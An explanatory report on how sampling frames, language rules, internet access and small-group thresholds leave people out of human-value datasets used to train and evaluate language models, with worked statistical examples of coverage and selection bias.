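# Who Is Missing from Datasets of Human Values: Sample Cutoffs, Language Filters, Internet Access and Statistical Remedies

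## How people's answers become data on human values

A value dataset is a collection of people's answers, ratings or choices that AI developers and researchers use to train a model on human values or to test it against them. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users ask them about abortion, religion and how to raise a child. Developers have no set of correct answers for many of these questions, so they use what people say they value or prefer. They can collect answers from only a small part of the public, and some groups are missing entirely because they are offline, do not speak a language of the survey, or are too few for an analyst to keep.

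### Surveys, ratings and consultations

Social scientists were collecting data on human values decades before developers began training chatbots. Their best-known effort is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981. According to the Center for Political Studies, in *World Values Survey (WVS)*, the survey has covered more than 120 countries since then, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. In the seventh wave (2017–2022), interviewers mostly met people face to face. Each country had to reach the equivalent of 1,200 randomly chosen respondents, or 1,000 if its population was under 2 million, and at least 1,500 if it was large and diverse, like China or the United States. The survey asked about politics, religion and ethics rather than how a machine should talk, but AI researchers later used the answers.

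Ratings of model answers come closer to what developers want to shape. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, fill in a survey about themselves and then talk live with 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. For some conversations, the researchers asked participants to raise something that represented their values or that their community disagrees on. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Many rating datasets lack these profiles, so nobody can work out who is missing from them. Because they had the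 profiles, Kirk and colleagues could report that their own sample still skews White, Western and educated.

AI companies also consult the public directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. They ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their ranking. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of its model Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's own users in 70 languages about their hopes and fears.

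### What developers do with the answers

One use of people's answers is to train language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score, which is high if people would probably prefer that answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Since everyone's picks train one reward model, the score works like an average and hides disagreement. Disagreement is common. When PRISM participants described their ideal model, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found, 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other given value. Groups that made no picks have no influence on the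 score, though their members get the same model as everyone else.

Researchers also use value datasets to score a finished model against a population. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, took 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey and had each model state what percentage it would give to every answer option. They set this split beside the split among a country's actual respondents. For one question their score is

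score = 1 − (distance between the two splits) / (number of options − 1)

and they averaged it over all the questions. The distance grows with the share of answers one would have to move to turn one split into the other, and with how many steps along the answer scale those answers would have to travel. Identical splits score 1. GPT-5 had the best average across 66 countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and only 0.786 for Egypt. A group with no respondents in its country's file has no split to compare with, so a model can be badly wrong about that group without losing a point.

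The remaining use of people's answers is in writing rules for models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, and both companies use these documents in training. OpenAI calls its Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, while Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In its consultation, OpenAI had a reasoning model use only the Spec to rank the same replies that participants had ranked. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them to internal review, where the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a more direct link between public input and training. Its researchers trained a model on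 a constitution that members of the public had helped write. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did no worse in language or mathematics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for public input into constitutions of this kind and found only one attempt, limited to US citizens.

When a company writes the rules, it also makes the final decision, so taking part in a consultation is little guarantee of influence. But an objection must be recorded before it can even become a proposal.

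### From a population to a published number

A dataset of human values goes through several steps between the people it should describe and the figure a developer uses, and people drop out at each step. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* documents most of these steps for one country.

| Stage | Who is still in | The New Zealand survey |
|---|---|---|
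| Target population | Everyone whose values the makers want to describe | Adults aged 18 or over |
| Frame | Those on the list or channel through which the makers can reach people | People on the electoral roll |
| Invited | Those whom the makers contact | A sample several times larger than 1,200, by post |
| Answered | Those who reply | 1,200 people, after up to four mailings |
| Passed filters | Those who meet the makers' rules on language, eligibility and quality | Respondents whose questionnaires the investigators checked for completeness and clarity |
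| Passed the threshold | Those whose group has enough respondents | Up to whoever analyses the data |
| Counted | Those whose answers enter the final figure | Up to whoever analyses the data |

Even this careful survey has a gap at the second step. The World Values Survey's general definition of its target population takes in anyone who has lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their citizenship. The New Zealand roll lists citizens and permanent residents. Someone on a temporary work visa can belong to the target population and still have no chance of receiving the questionnaire. Further down, the investigators expected too many replies from older people and too few from the young. (The order of the steps also varies: a company that requires participants to read English applies that filter before the first question.)

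It matters a good deal where on this path a group disappears, because the remedy depends on it.

Some people never had a chance to take part. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that the fieldwork excluded only Jeju Island, because it holds less than 1% of the population. No later calculation can recover the islanders' answers. Weighting a sample can make this kind of gap harder to see. Anthropic (2026) published the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans from the online panel of the polling firm YouGov. The survey covered internet users aged 16 and over, but the company weighted the answers to match all US residents of that age by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. In effect, an online pensioner in Ohio stands in for an offline one. That works if the two think alike, but there is some reason to doubt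 that they do. In an earlier programme of public consultations funded by OpenAI, some teams found that people they had recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI.

Other people are reached but then excluded by a rule. OpenAI let participants explain their rankings in their native language but admitted only those who could read English, and it lists this requirement as a source of selection bias in its results. Rules about answers also exclude people. Anthropic interviewed Claude users in December 2025 and removed those who did not answer the question about their concerns. Such filters are often justified, because an analyst can do little with an empty or unintelligible reply, but they still determine who remains in the data.

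The last way people go missing is that they give a usable answer and the analyst leaves it out. An inclusion threshold removes every group with fewer than a set number of respondents, and a summary can leave out opinions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria for a good reply that participants in OpenAI's consultation had written or rated, about 15 per prompt. They also made a short version with at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. Anyone who distrusts the short version can use the long one. Similarly, a new analysis can restore groups that a threshold removed, if somebody kept their data. Including people whom a filter turned away requires a different rule or a translation, and including people outside the sampling frame requires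 new fieldwork.

### How far chance can move a small group's answer

Analysts have a respectable reason for dropping small groups. Suppose that exactly half of a large group agrees with a statement. Thirty members picked at random will rarely split 15 to 15, and a split of 19 to 11 would surprise no statistician. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

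Here p is the share who agree and n the number of respondents. If one repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. This is the "margin of error" of newspaper polls. At p = 50%, where it is widest, it comes to:

| Respondents | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | about ±18 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | about ±10 points |
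| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a small group needs about as many respondents as a large one for the same precision.

The formula assumes a simple random sample, and most real samples are less informative. For the 51,993 Americans of the Public Record, it gives a national margin of about ±0.4 points, while Anthropic states ±0.6. Weighting widens the margin because some answers then count for more than others, and here it leaves the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of half the size. Statisticians call that smaller number the effective sample size, and the World Values Survey uses it to set its national targets. In Wyoming the stated margin is ±9.1 points, roughly what 116 randomly chosen people would give. These margins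 measure only the random error from sampling people within the frame, so a survey that excludes everyone offline can have a tiny margin and still be wrong about the whole population.

### A group of twenty in a survey of two thousand

A hypothetical survey has a simple random sample of 2,000 respondents from a population in which one group makes up 1%. About 20 respondents should belong to that group, though chance could easily make it 12 or 28. In the group, 80% agree with some statement, compared with 50% of everyone else.

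With all groups included, the share of the whole population that agrees is

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.3%

and without the group it is 50.0%. Leaving out every one of its members moves the total by 0.3 points. The survey's own margin of error is about 2.2 points, some seven times as much, so anyone who compares the total with a rival poll will find nothing wrong.

For the group, the difference is 30 points. On the score that Liu and colleagues used, a model that gives 50% agreement on this statement no matter who is asking gets 0.997 against the whole population but 0.70 against the group, which is lower than DeepSeek-R1's average for Egypt. Even twenty respondents are enough to signal a problem. If 16 of them agree, the formula puts the group's agreement between 62% and 98%. The formula is crude for a sample this small, but better ones, which give a lower range, also exclude 50%. An analyst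 who requires 30 respondents per group would discard this evidence and have only the total.

The 0.3 points are small because the group is only 1% of the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) expresses a population's answer as the sum of each group's answer times its share of the population, so a group moves the total by its share times its distance from the rest, here 0.01 × 30. The paper gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second is off by 60 points for each group, but its total of 50% is correct because the errors cancel.

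## Deciding who should count and finding who is offline

Before drawing a sample, the makers of a value dataset have to decide whose values it should describe. They might choose all of humanity, the residents of a country or the users of a product. That decision alone can exclude billions of people.

### Humanity, a country's residents or a product's users

A company's own users are the easiest population to define, because the company already has a list of them. Anthropic chose them for its interviews. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset meant to draw on a slightly broader population, people who resemble the users of generative AI in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, contains more than 233,000 comparisons between model replies.

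Sampling from user lists leaves out people who have to live with a model's values without using it, such as a bank clerk who has no account but whose employer replaces her with a chatbot. It also leaves out people who tried a chatbot, found its views offensive and stopped using it, so the dataset misses their objections.

Researchers who want to represent the residents of countries can use existing social science surveys. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The survey covers fewer than half of the world's countries. The researchers used language models to turn each respondent's answers into training examples, each with a question, a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably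 reject. Doing this for everybody would have been expensive, so the first release covers 20 countries with 100 people each. The same method would work for the other 72, but the dataset does not yet include them.

Cutting each country's sample to 100 people can also leave out small minorities. A national sample of 1,200 would include about 12 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, while a sample of 100 would include one on average and have roughly a 37% chance of including none. Agarwal and colleagues matched their 100 people to the country by sex, age and education, which doesn't guarantee that a religious or linguistic minority is included.

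Researchers who want to represent all of humanity still have to choose which countries to survey. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covered 21 countries in 36 languages, representing 63% of the world's population. The figure is that high because a few of those countries are very populous. The other 37%, about three billion people, live in countries the survey didn't cover. Leaving out a small country hardly changes the total, as with small groups within a country.

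### People without a household and groups without a question

Even in a country that a survey covers, the target population can exclude some residents. The World Values Survey requires people to live in a private household, which excludes prisoners, residents of care homes, soldiers in barracks and people who sleep on the street. Refugees can also be excluded because they live in a camp or arrived too recently to meet the six-month rule. Nomadic herders may well be eligible, but an interviewer who works from a list of addresses is unlikely to find them. For many questions, these omissions make little difference to a national total, but they matter more if someone uses the answers to teach a model what people think about prisons or asylum.

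Other groups take part but cannot be found in the data, because no question identifies them. Zhang and colleagues wanted ethnically diverse annotators (the people who compare the replies), but official statistics on ethnicity are limited or non-existent in India, France and Italy, so they used proxies: immigrants and non-immigrants in France, foreign nationals and Italians in Italy, and Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other people in India. Under these categories, a woman born in Lyon to Senegalese parents counts as a non-immigrant, and an Indian Dalit and an Indian Brahmin can end up in the same group. The researchers acknowledge that the proxies may leave some groups underrepresented, but the data cannot show which ones, or whether any are missing entirely.

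Asking open questions about identity is an easy precaution against poorly chosen categories. Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, reasoning that no fixed list covers how people identify themselves across cultures. They then sorted the descriptions into broader categories for analysis. Anyone who disagrees with those categories can sort the original descriptions differently.

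Very small groups can also disappear when researchers tidy up a sample. In Community Alignment, 0.7% of the 672 American annotators, about five people, gave their gender as something other than male or female. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 350 Americans whose age, gender and ethnicity came closer to their targets, and it contains none of the five. (A second subset, limited to people who completed at least ten conversations, has about three.)

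Finally, a dataset can include people without offering them the answer they want. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four model-written replies, the most that raters usually see, included at least one that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. The average across 21 models was 15%. When they asked a model to write four replies reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A devout participant who sees four secular replies will pick the one she dislikes least, and the dataset will record it as her preference.

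### Two billion people offline

Most recent datasets and consultations on AI collect answers online, which also excludes people without internet access. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Facts and Figures 2026* that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet this year, and about 2 billion do not. The share online has risen from 74% in 2025, but access remains very uneven, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

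Lack of mobile coverage explains little of this. According to ITU, 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight of those offline do too. Price is a bigger obstacle in some places. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times ITU's affordability target. A lack of digital skills is another obstacle.

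Not everyone who counts as an internet user can take part in an online study. The average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 gigabytes of data a month, compared with 20 in high-income countries. Someone who occasionally checks messages on a relative's phone may count as online under ITU's definition, but will probably not spend an hour comparing chatbot replies. The published percentages are best read as upper limits on the share of people an online survey could reach.

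### How far the missing people can move an answer

How wrong an online survey is depends on how many people are offline and on how differently they think. The answer of a whole population is an average of the online and offline answers, weighted by the size of the two groups. Subtracting it from the online answer gives the coverage bias, the error that comes from reaching only those online:

coverage bias = offline share × (online answer − offline answer)

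Suppose 60% of people online agree with a statement and 50% of people offline do. If 24% of the population is offline, overall agreement is 57.6%, so an online survey's estimate is 2.4 points too high. In a low-income country where 68% are offline, overall agreement is 53.2% and the estimate is too high by 6.8 points. The table applies the formula to ITU's figures.

| Population | Online | Offline | Bias if the answers differ by 10 points | Bias if they differ by 20 points |
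|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 76% | 24% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| High-income countries | 93% | 7% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 68% | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Urban residents | 82% | 18% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rural residents | 63% | 37% | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Men | 79% | 21% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Women | 74% | 26% | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | 14% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| All other ages | 74% | 26% | 2.6 | 5.2 |

In a low-income country, a difference of only 10 points between people online and offline therefore produces a bias more than twice the 3-point margin of error of a random sample of 1,000.

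An analyst who assumes nothing about what offline people think can still set limits on the share of a population that agrees with a statement, though the limits are often wide. If half of the people online agree, anywhere from none to all of those offline could agree too. The true share would then be between 38% and 62% for the world, and between 16% and 84% for a low-income country. Any narrower range requires an assumption about the views of people offline.

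### What is known about the difference in opinion

Estimates of the share of people who are offline are fairly good, but the difference between their opinions and those of people online is much harder to measure, because someone has to interview them. A face-to-face survey that also asked about internet use would provide the comparison. For attitudes to AI, the closest large measurement compares people who use AI with people who do not. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. Similarly, 46% of daily users at work worried that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work.

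All of these respondents belonged to an online panel, so the 16 points do not measure the gap between people online and offline. But they point in the same direction as what some of the ten teams that OpenAI paid to test new forms of public consultation noticed. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that these teams saw optimism among people recruited online, and that it went together with greater support for how AI models behave in general. Over-sampling such people is a problem when the aim is to find out how models should behave.

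If offline Americans differed from online ones by the same 16 points, and 7% of Americans were offline, as in the average high-income country, the bias would be about 1.1 points, nearly twice the survey's stated margin of error. Weighting by age and education would probably remove some of the difference, though nobody can tell how much. In a low-income country, the same 16-point difference would produce a bias of almost 11 points.

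Some questions are affected less. Anthropic also looked at the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and in private life. They worry less than the public about every harm on the survey's list, but 74% of them want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone. A 3-point gap would distort the results only slightly, even in a country where most people are offline. Researchers therefore have to judge for each question whether an online sample is good enough.

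Coverage bias can be more misleading in comparisons between countries than within one. In Anthropic's interviews, about 24% of participants from sub-Saharan Africa were negative about AI on balance, compared with almost 36% in Western Europe. Suppose the populations of a rich country and a poor one hold the same views overall, and in both countries people online are 16 points less negative than people offline. An online survey would understate negative views by about 1 point in the rich country and by 11 in the poor one, where more people are offline, so it would show a 10-point difference that does not exist. The difference in Anthropic's interviews is between 11 and 12 points. The regional pattern may still be real, and Anthropic offers other explanations for it, such as AI not yet having entered many workplaces in poorer countries. But it also lists the possibility that its users there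 are enthusiastic early adopters, and the interviews alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

### How the main datasets found their participants

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a British online marketplace where people take part in studies for pay. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they could order samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, with at least 300 people in each. Elsewhere they opened a separate study in every country with more than one eligible worker, 33 countries in all, and set quotas so that each region would have a similar number of participants. Without the quotas, most participants would have been European or North American. Countries with fewer than two eligible people on Prolific could not have their own study.

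PRISM's count of 75 countries overstates its reach because it records where participants were born. A Nigerian who has lived in London since childhood adds Nigeria to the count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who reused the data, found that the Global South was represented by only one country in Africa, two in South America and one unidentified country in Asia. Agarwal and colleagues point out that more than 40% of participants come from the United Kingdom and the United States. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that including the two census-matched samples skews the whole dataset towards Western countries that AI research already over-represents. They also found that these samples did not quite match recent census figures, and corrected only part of the mismatch.

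Prolific's shortage of participants in some countries also affects the testing of models. Agarwal and colleagues used survey answers to train a separate model for each of five countries, and then wanted local people to judge whether the replies reflected values commonly held there. They did this in India, Brazil and Japan, but Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so no local people judged the models for those two countries.

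The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, also relies on Prolific for its worldwide consultations. Its *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which participants answer questions and react to each other's views. By the end of 2025 the organisation had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe".

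According to Prolific, each region's share of the sample equals its share of the world's population, so if 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of participants do too. In regions with many available participants, the company also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions where people are harder to reach, anyone from any country in the region can join until the places are filled. A quota for sub-Saharan Africa could fill up with young graduates from Nairobi and Lagos, and the regional percentage would still be correct. Even with the right regional proportions, the sample cannot represent the quarter of humanity that is offline.

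The organisation had a good reason for accepting this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and that of a global assembly at more than $10 million. Its first online pilot, with 1,200 people in 68 countries, was between 10 and 100 times cheaper. Repeating an imperfect survey every two months may well be worth more than holding one excellent assembly, at least for tracking how opinions change among people who are online. Repeating it does not help to find out what people who are offline think.

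OpenAI's consultation was about as large as a single round of the Global Dialogues but covered fewer countries. Participants outside the United States lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. OpenAI concedes that its sample was small compared with the world's population. When Hitzig and colleagues later tested the criteria that these participants had written and rated, they invited the original group back and added 297 new people from 31 countries. The criteria predicted the newcomers' choices somewhat better than chance, as they did for the original group. This check is useful but limited, because the new participants ranked replies and did not contribute to the criteria. The test could not show whether people from the additional countries would have asked for something that no one in the first group thought of.

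Zhang and colleagues at Meta hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling company and gave it target figures for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but too many of them did not go on to do the work. In India 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed live help by video call, which led to late or unfinished work. They made up only 4% of the Indian sample. Education was the hardest target to meet, partly because everybody needed some English. About 82% of the Indian annotators had completed a degree or other course after secondary school.

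The researchers ran a second wave aimed at underrepresented groups. They then selected balanced subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that come within 10 percentage points of their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education, and they warn readers not to treat the subsets as fully representative. The targets describe users of generative AI where such figures were available, so the dataset would still have left out people who have never used a chatbot even if it had met every target.

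Anthropic had the simplest recruitment. Over one week, it invited everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. They were spread unevenly across those countries. Nearly half came from North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (15,000), while about 5,000 came from South Asia, home to about a quarter of humanity, and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. These figures reflect self-selection, since people first chose to use Claude and then chose to talk about it. Anthropic concedes that its participants are active users who had already found AI worthwhile.

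Such a caveat is easy to forget. Anthropic's report first stated that 67% of people around the world view AI positively. A day after publication, the company corrected the sentence to refer to 67% of interviewees.

### Why a large sample does not cure selection

With more than 80,000 interviews, one might hope that the peculiarities of individual participants cancel out. Random peculiarities do. A tendency for certain kinds of people to take part does not, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 how to calculate the damage. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give his formula for the error of a simple, unweighted sample average:

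error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5. The remaining term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the entire population between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. If people who agree with a statement are more likely to take part than people who disagree, ρ is positive. The formula is exact for any sample, however the researchers obtained it.

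Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. In a population of 300 million, a typical value would be around 0.00006. Without random selection nothing holds it down, and values that look negligible turn out to be disastrous. Meng expressed the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For a sample of 3 million out of 300 million people, f is 0.01. If the correlation is 0.005, the first factor is about 0.0101 and the second is 40,000. Their product is roughly 400, so the 3 million responses are about as informative as a simple random sample of 400 people.

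Suppose that 150 million people agree with a statement and 150 million disagree. If 1.05% of those who agree take part and 0.95% of those who disagree do, the correlation between agreeing and taking part is almost exactly 0.005. Nobody would notice such a small difference, yet 52.5% of the sample now agrees instead of 50%. An error of 2.5 points is typical of a random sample of 400, but the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 points for this sample of 3 million. An analyst would publish 52.5% with great confidence and be wrong by about forty times the stated margin. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

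The same reasoning applies to the Anthropic interviews. If a population is evenly divided on some view, and people who hold it are 20% more likely to give an interview than people who do not, 54.5% of the sample will hold the view, whether the sample has 800 members or 80,000. With that error of 4.5 points, 80,508 interviews estimate the population's opinion about as accurately as 120 random ones would. Nobody knows whether 20% is realistic here, and the figure will vary with the view, though it seems low for enthusiasm about AI. The interviews remain valuable for other purposes, such as discovering hopes and fears that no questionnaire would have listed.

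Meng's effective sample size accounts for selection that remains after weighting, unlike the one pollsters usually report. Pollsters have a reason to leave this selection out, since they cannot calculate ρ without the answers of people who did not take part. An outside source sometimes provides those answers, as an election does for a poll about voting, but no such source exists for opinions on how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia.

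Kawano and colleagues describe two ways of reducing the correlation without knowing its size, and later methods for small groups build on both. One is to estimate how likely each kind of person was to take part and give more weight to the unlikely ones. The other is to build a model that predicts people's answers from traits such as age and education, and apply it to the whole population. Weighting has trouble with people who are offline. Someone with a 1% chance of taking part gets a weight of 100, but someone with no chance would need an infinite weight, and nobody like that is in the sample to receive it. The model can produce a prediction for offline people, but only by assuming, for example, that an offline widow of 70 with a primary education thinks like an online widow with the same age and education. That assumption becomes less plausible the more internet access depends on things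 the survey did not record.

### The group of twenty becomes a group of ten

Suppose the invented survey of 2,000 people moves online, and 38% of people in the 1% group are online, compared with 76% of everyone else. The group then makes up only about 0.5% of the people the survey can reach. If the survey still collects 2,000 answers, about 10 will come from the group instead of 20.

Agreement from 16 out of 20 people was enough to show that the group differed from everyone else, but agreement from 8 out of 10 is not, even though the percentage is the same. A suitable 95% interval for so small a sample runs from 44% to 97%, which includes 50%. Counting each of the ten people twice would restore the group to its proper 1% of the total, but it would give the analyst no new information about the group.

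So far the example assumes that the group's online and offline members think alike. Suppose instead that only 60% of those online agree, perhaps because they are younger and live in cities. For the whole group to reach 80%, about 92% of its offline members must agree. On average, 6 of the group's 10 respondents will now say yes, so the survey understates the group's agreement by 20 points and shrinks the gap between the group and everyone else from 30 points to 10. The population total changes by only 0.2 points, even after the analyst has corrected the group's weight.

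## Checking which languages shut people out

Language can exclude people even when an online survey can reach them. It can stop them at the invitation, the entry requirement or the questionnaire, or when they have to type an answer. If they get past all of these, the model whose replies they rate may write their language badly, or software may delete what they wrote after misidentifying the language.

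### Invitations and fluency requirements

Someone who cannot read a survey invitation usually leaves no trace in the data. Even when survey makers learn that a person doesn't speak the survey's language, they may leave that person out of their figures. The World Values Survey's *Study Description*, a form on which national teams describe their fieldwork, has a line for sampled people who are "not eligible", with the examples "ill, dead, non-English speaking, not at this address". If a team contacts 1,000 people, 100 of whom speak no English, and 540 of the others reply, the response rate is 54%. Removing the 100 as ineligible raises it to 60%. An auditor should therefore ask how many people the team excluded because of their language before looking at the response rate.

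Fluency requirements are more visible. Kirk and colleagues admitted only English speakers to PRISM and list this among its remaining biases. Zhang and colleagues found that about 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in another language. The share of people excluded by such a rule varies by country. About 96% of Americans aged five or over speak English at home or speak it well, but only about 61% of people in Nigeria and 19% in India speak English. PRISM's participants in India therefore come from at most a fifth of the population, most of whom learned English at school.

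Even the missing 4% of Americans are nearly 13 million people. For *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) collected opinions, written explanations and general beliefs about the world from 858 English-speaking US residents. Hispanic people are underrepresented in this sample. The English requirement may be part of the reason, but men are also underrepresented, which the requirement can hardly explain.

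### Who falls below 15%

The World Values Survey has the best-known rule for choosing questionnaire languages. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each country needs a translation into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of its population. Lithuania's 2021 census, which counted 2.81 million residents, shows what this means for minorities:

| Ethnicity | Share | People | Reaches 15%? |
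|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 84.6% | 2,378,000 | Yes |
| Polish | 6.5% | 183,000 | No |
| Russian | 5.0% | 141,000 | No |
| Belarusian | 1.0% | 28,000 | No |
| Ukrainian | 0.5% | 14,000 | No |

Ethnicity is only a rough guide to first language, since many Poles and Belarusians in the region grow up speaking Russian. But even if all four minorities spoke Russian at home, they would come to 13.0%. The rule requires a questionnaire only in Lithuanian, although up to 430,000 residents may have another first language. Many of them will manage in Lithuanian, but the rule does not require anyone to check whether they can.

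The languages required depend on the rule's exact wording. The World Values Survey's data record refers to languages "spoken by 15% or more" of the population, without saying that they must be first languages. Under this version, Russian could well qualify in Lithuania, where many older people learned it at school. This version would also clearly require English in Nigeria, which a first-language rule would not, because only about 10% of Nigerians speak English as their first language.

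A percentage rule works worst where no language dominates. In a country with ten languages of equal size, it would not require a translation into any of them. (US rules on language help at elections avoid some of this by also counting heads.)

National teams can go beyond the minimum. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021) records 129 interviews in Tsonga, a language spoken by well under 15% of South Africans. But many surveys use one language per country. The European Values Study's *High-quality fieldwork* reports that 14 of the 47 countries and regions in the study's 2008 round needed more than one.

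Datasets of ratings offer fewer languages. Community Alignment has five: English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Zhang and colleagues report that 66% of its comparisons are not in English, a large improvement on PRISM. But a Tamil speaker in Chennai could not take part in Tamil, and annotators needed some English whichever language they used.

### Reading and typing

An interviewer can read questions aloud to people who never learned to read, but an online form usually can't, and it often requires writing too. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues asked each participant to explain nine of their opinions in writing, and suspect this burdened people with weak typing skills. Such people may also have less influence on what a model learns, because in the same study the explanations that most helped a model predict a person's other opinions were more than twice as long as those that helped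 least.

Some languages have no established written form, so a written translation of the questionnaire will not help their speakers. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *general considerations* recommend asking local collaborators about unwritten languages while planning the survey. Recorded questions and spoken answers would work for these speakers and for people who cannot read the language they speak.

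### The same question in another language

Offering a survey in more languages creates a new problem, because translation can change a question's meaning. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to compare translated World Values Survey questionnaires with the English original. In the English version, children suffer "when a mother works for pay", but in the Vietnamese version they suffer when she spends too much time working. A Vietnamese respondent can agree with that without objecting to working mothers. The Hausa questionnaire used a word for terrorism where the English one referred to crime.

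These comparisons show that some questions differ between languages, but not how much this changes the answers. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other. Without this test, a difference between Hausa and English speakers in Nigeria could come from their views or from the questionnaire.

The test is easy with models because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in two languages. Liu and colleagues did this with eight models and ten countries. Switching from English to the language of the country's questionnaire brought the model's answers closer to the country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the researchers used Chinese, about as much as when they told the model in English to answer as a Chinese person. But GPT-5's match with Germany fell very slightly,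 from 0.883 to 0.880, when they used German.

Using the local language can also make a model understate real differences between countries. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer 24 questions about values in the roles of 12 Saudis and 12 Americans. In English, the gap between the two nationalities was 87% as large as the published gap, but in Arabic it was only 62% as large. When the questions and role descriptions were in different languages, the smaller gap was associated mainly with Arabic questions rather than Arabic role descriptions. Overall, though, the model's answers were about equally far from the published difference in both languages.

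An analyst also can't just subtract a fixed error for each language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares what counts as neutral in a model's answers across 16 languages and 14 political topics. Two languages could be far apart on one topic but close together, or in the opposite order, on another.

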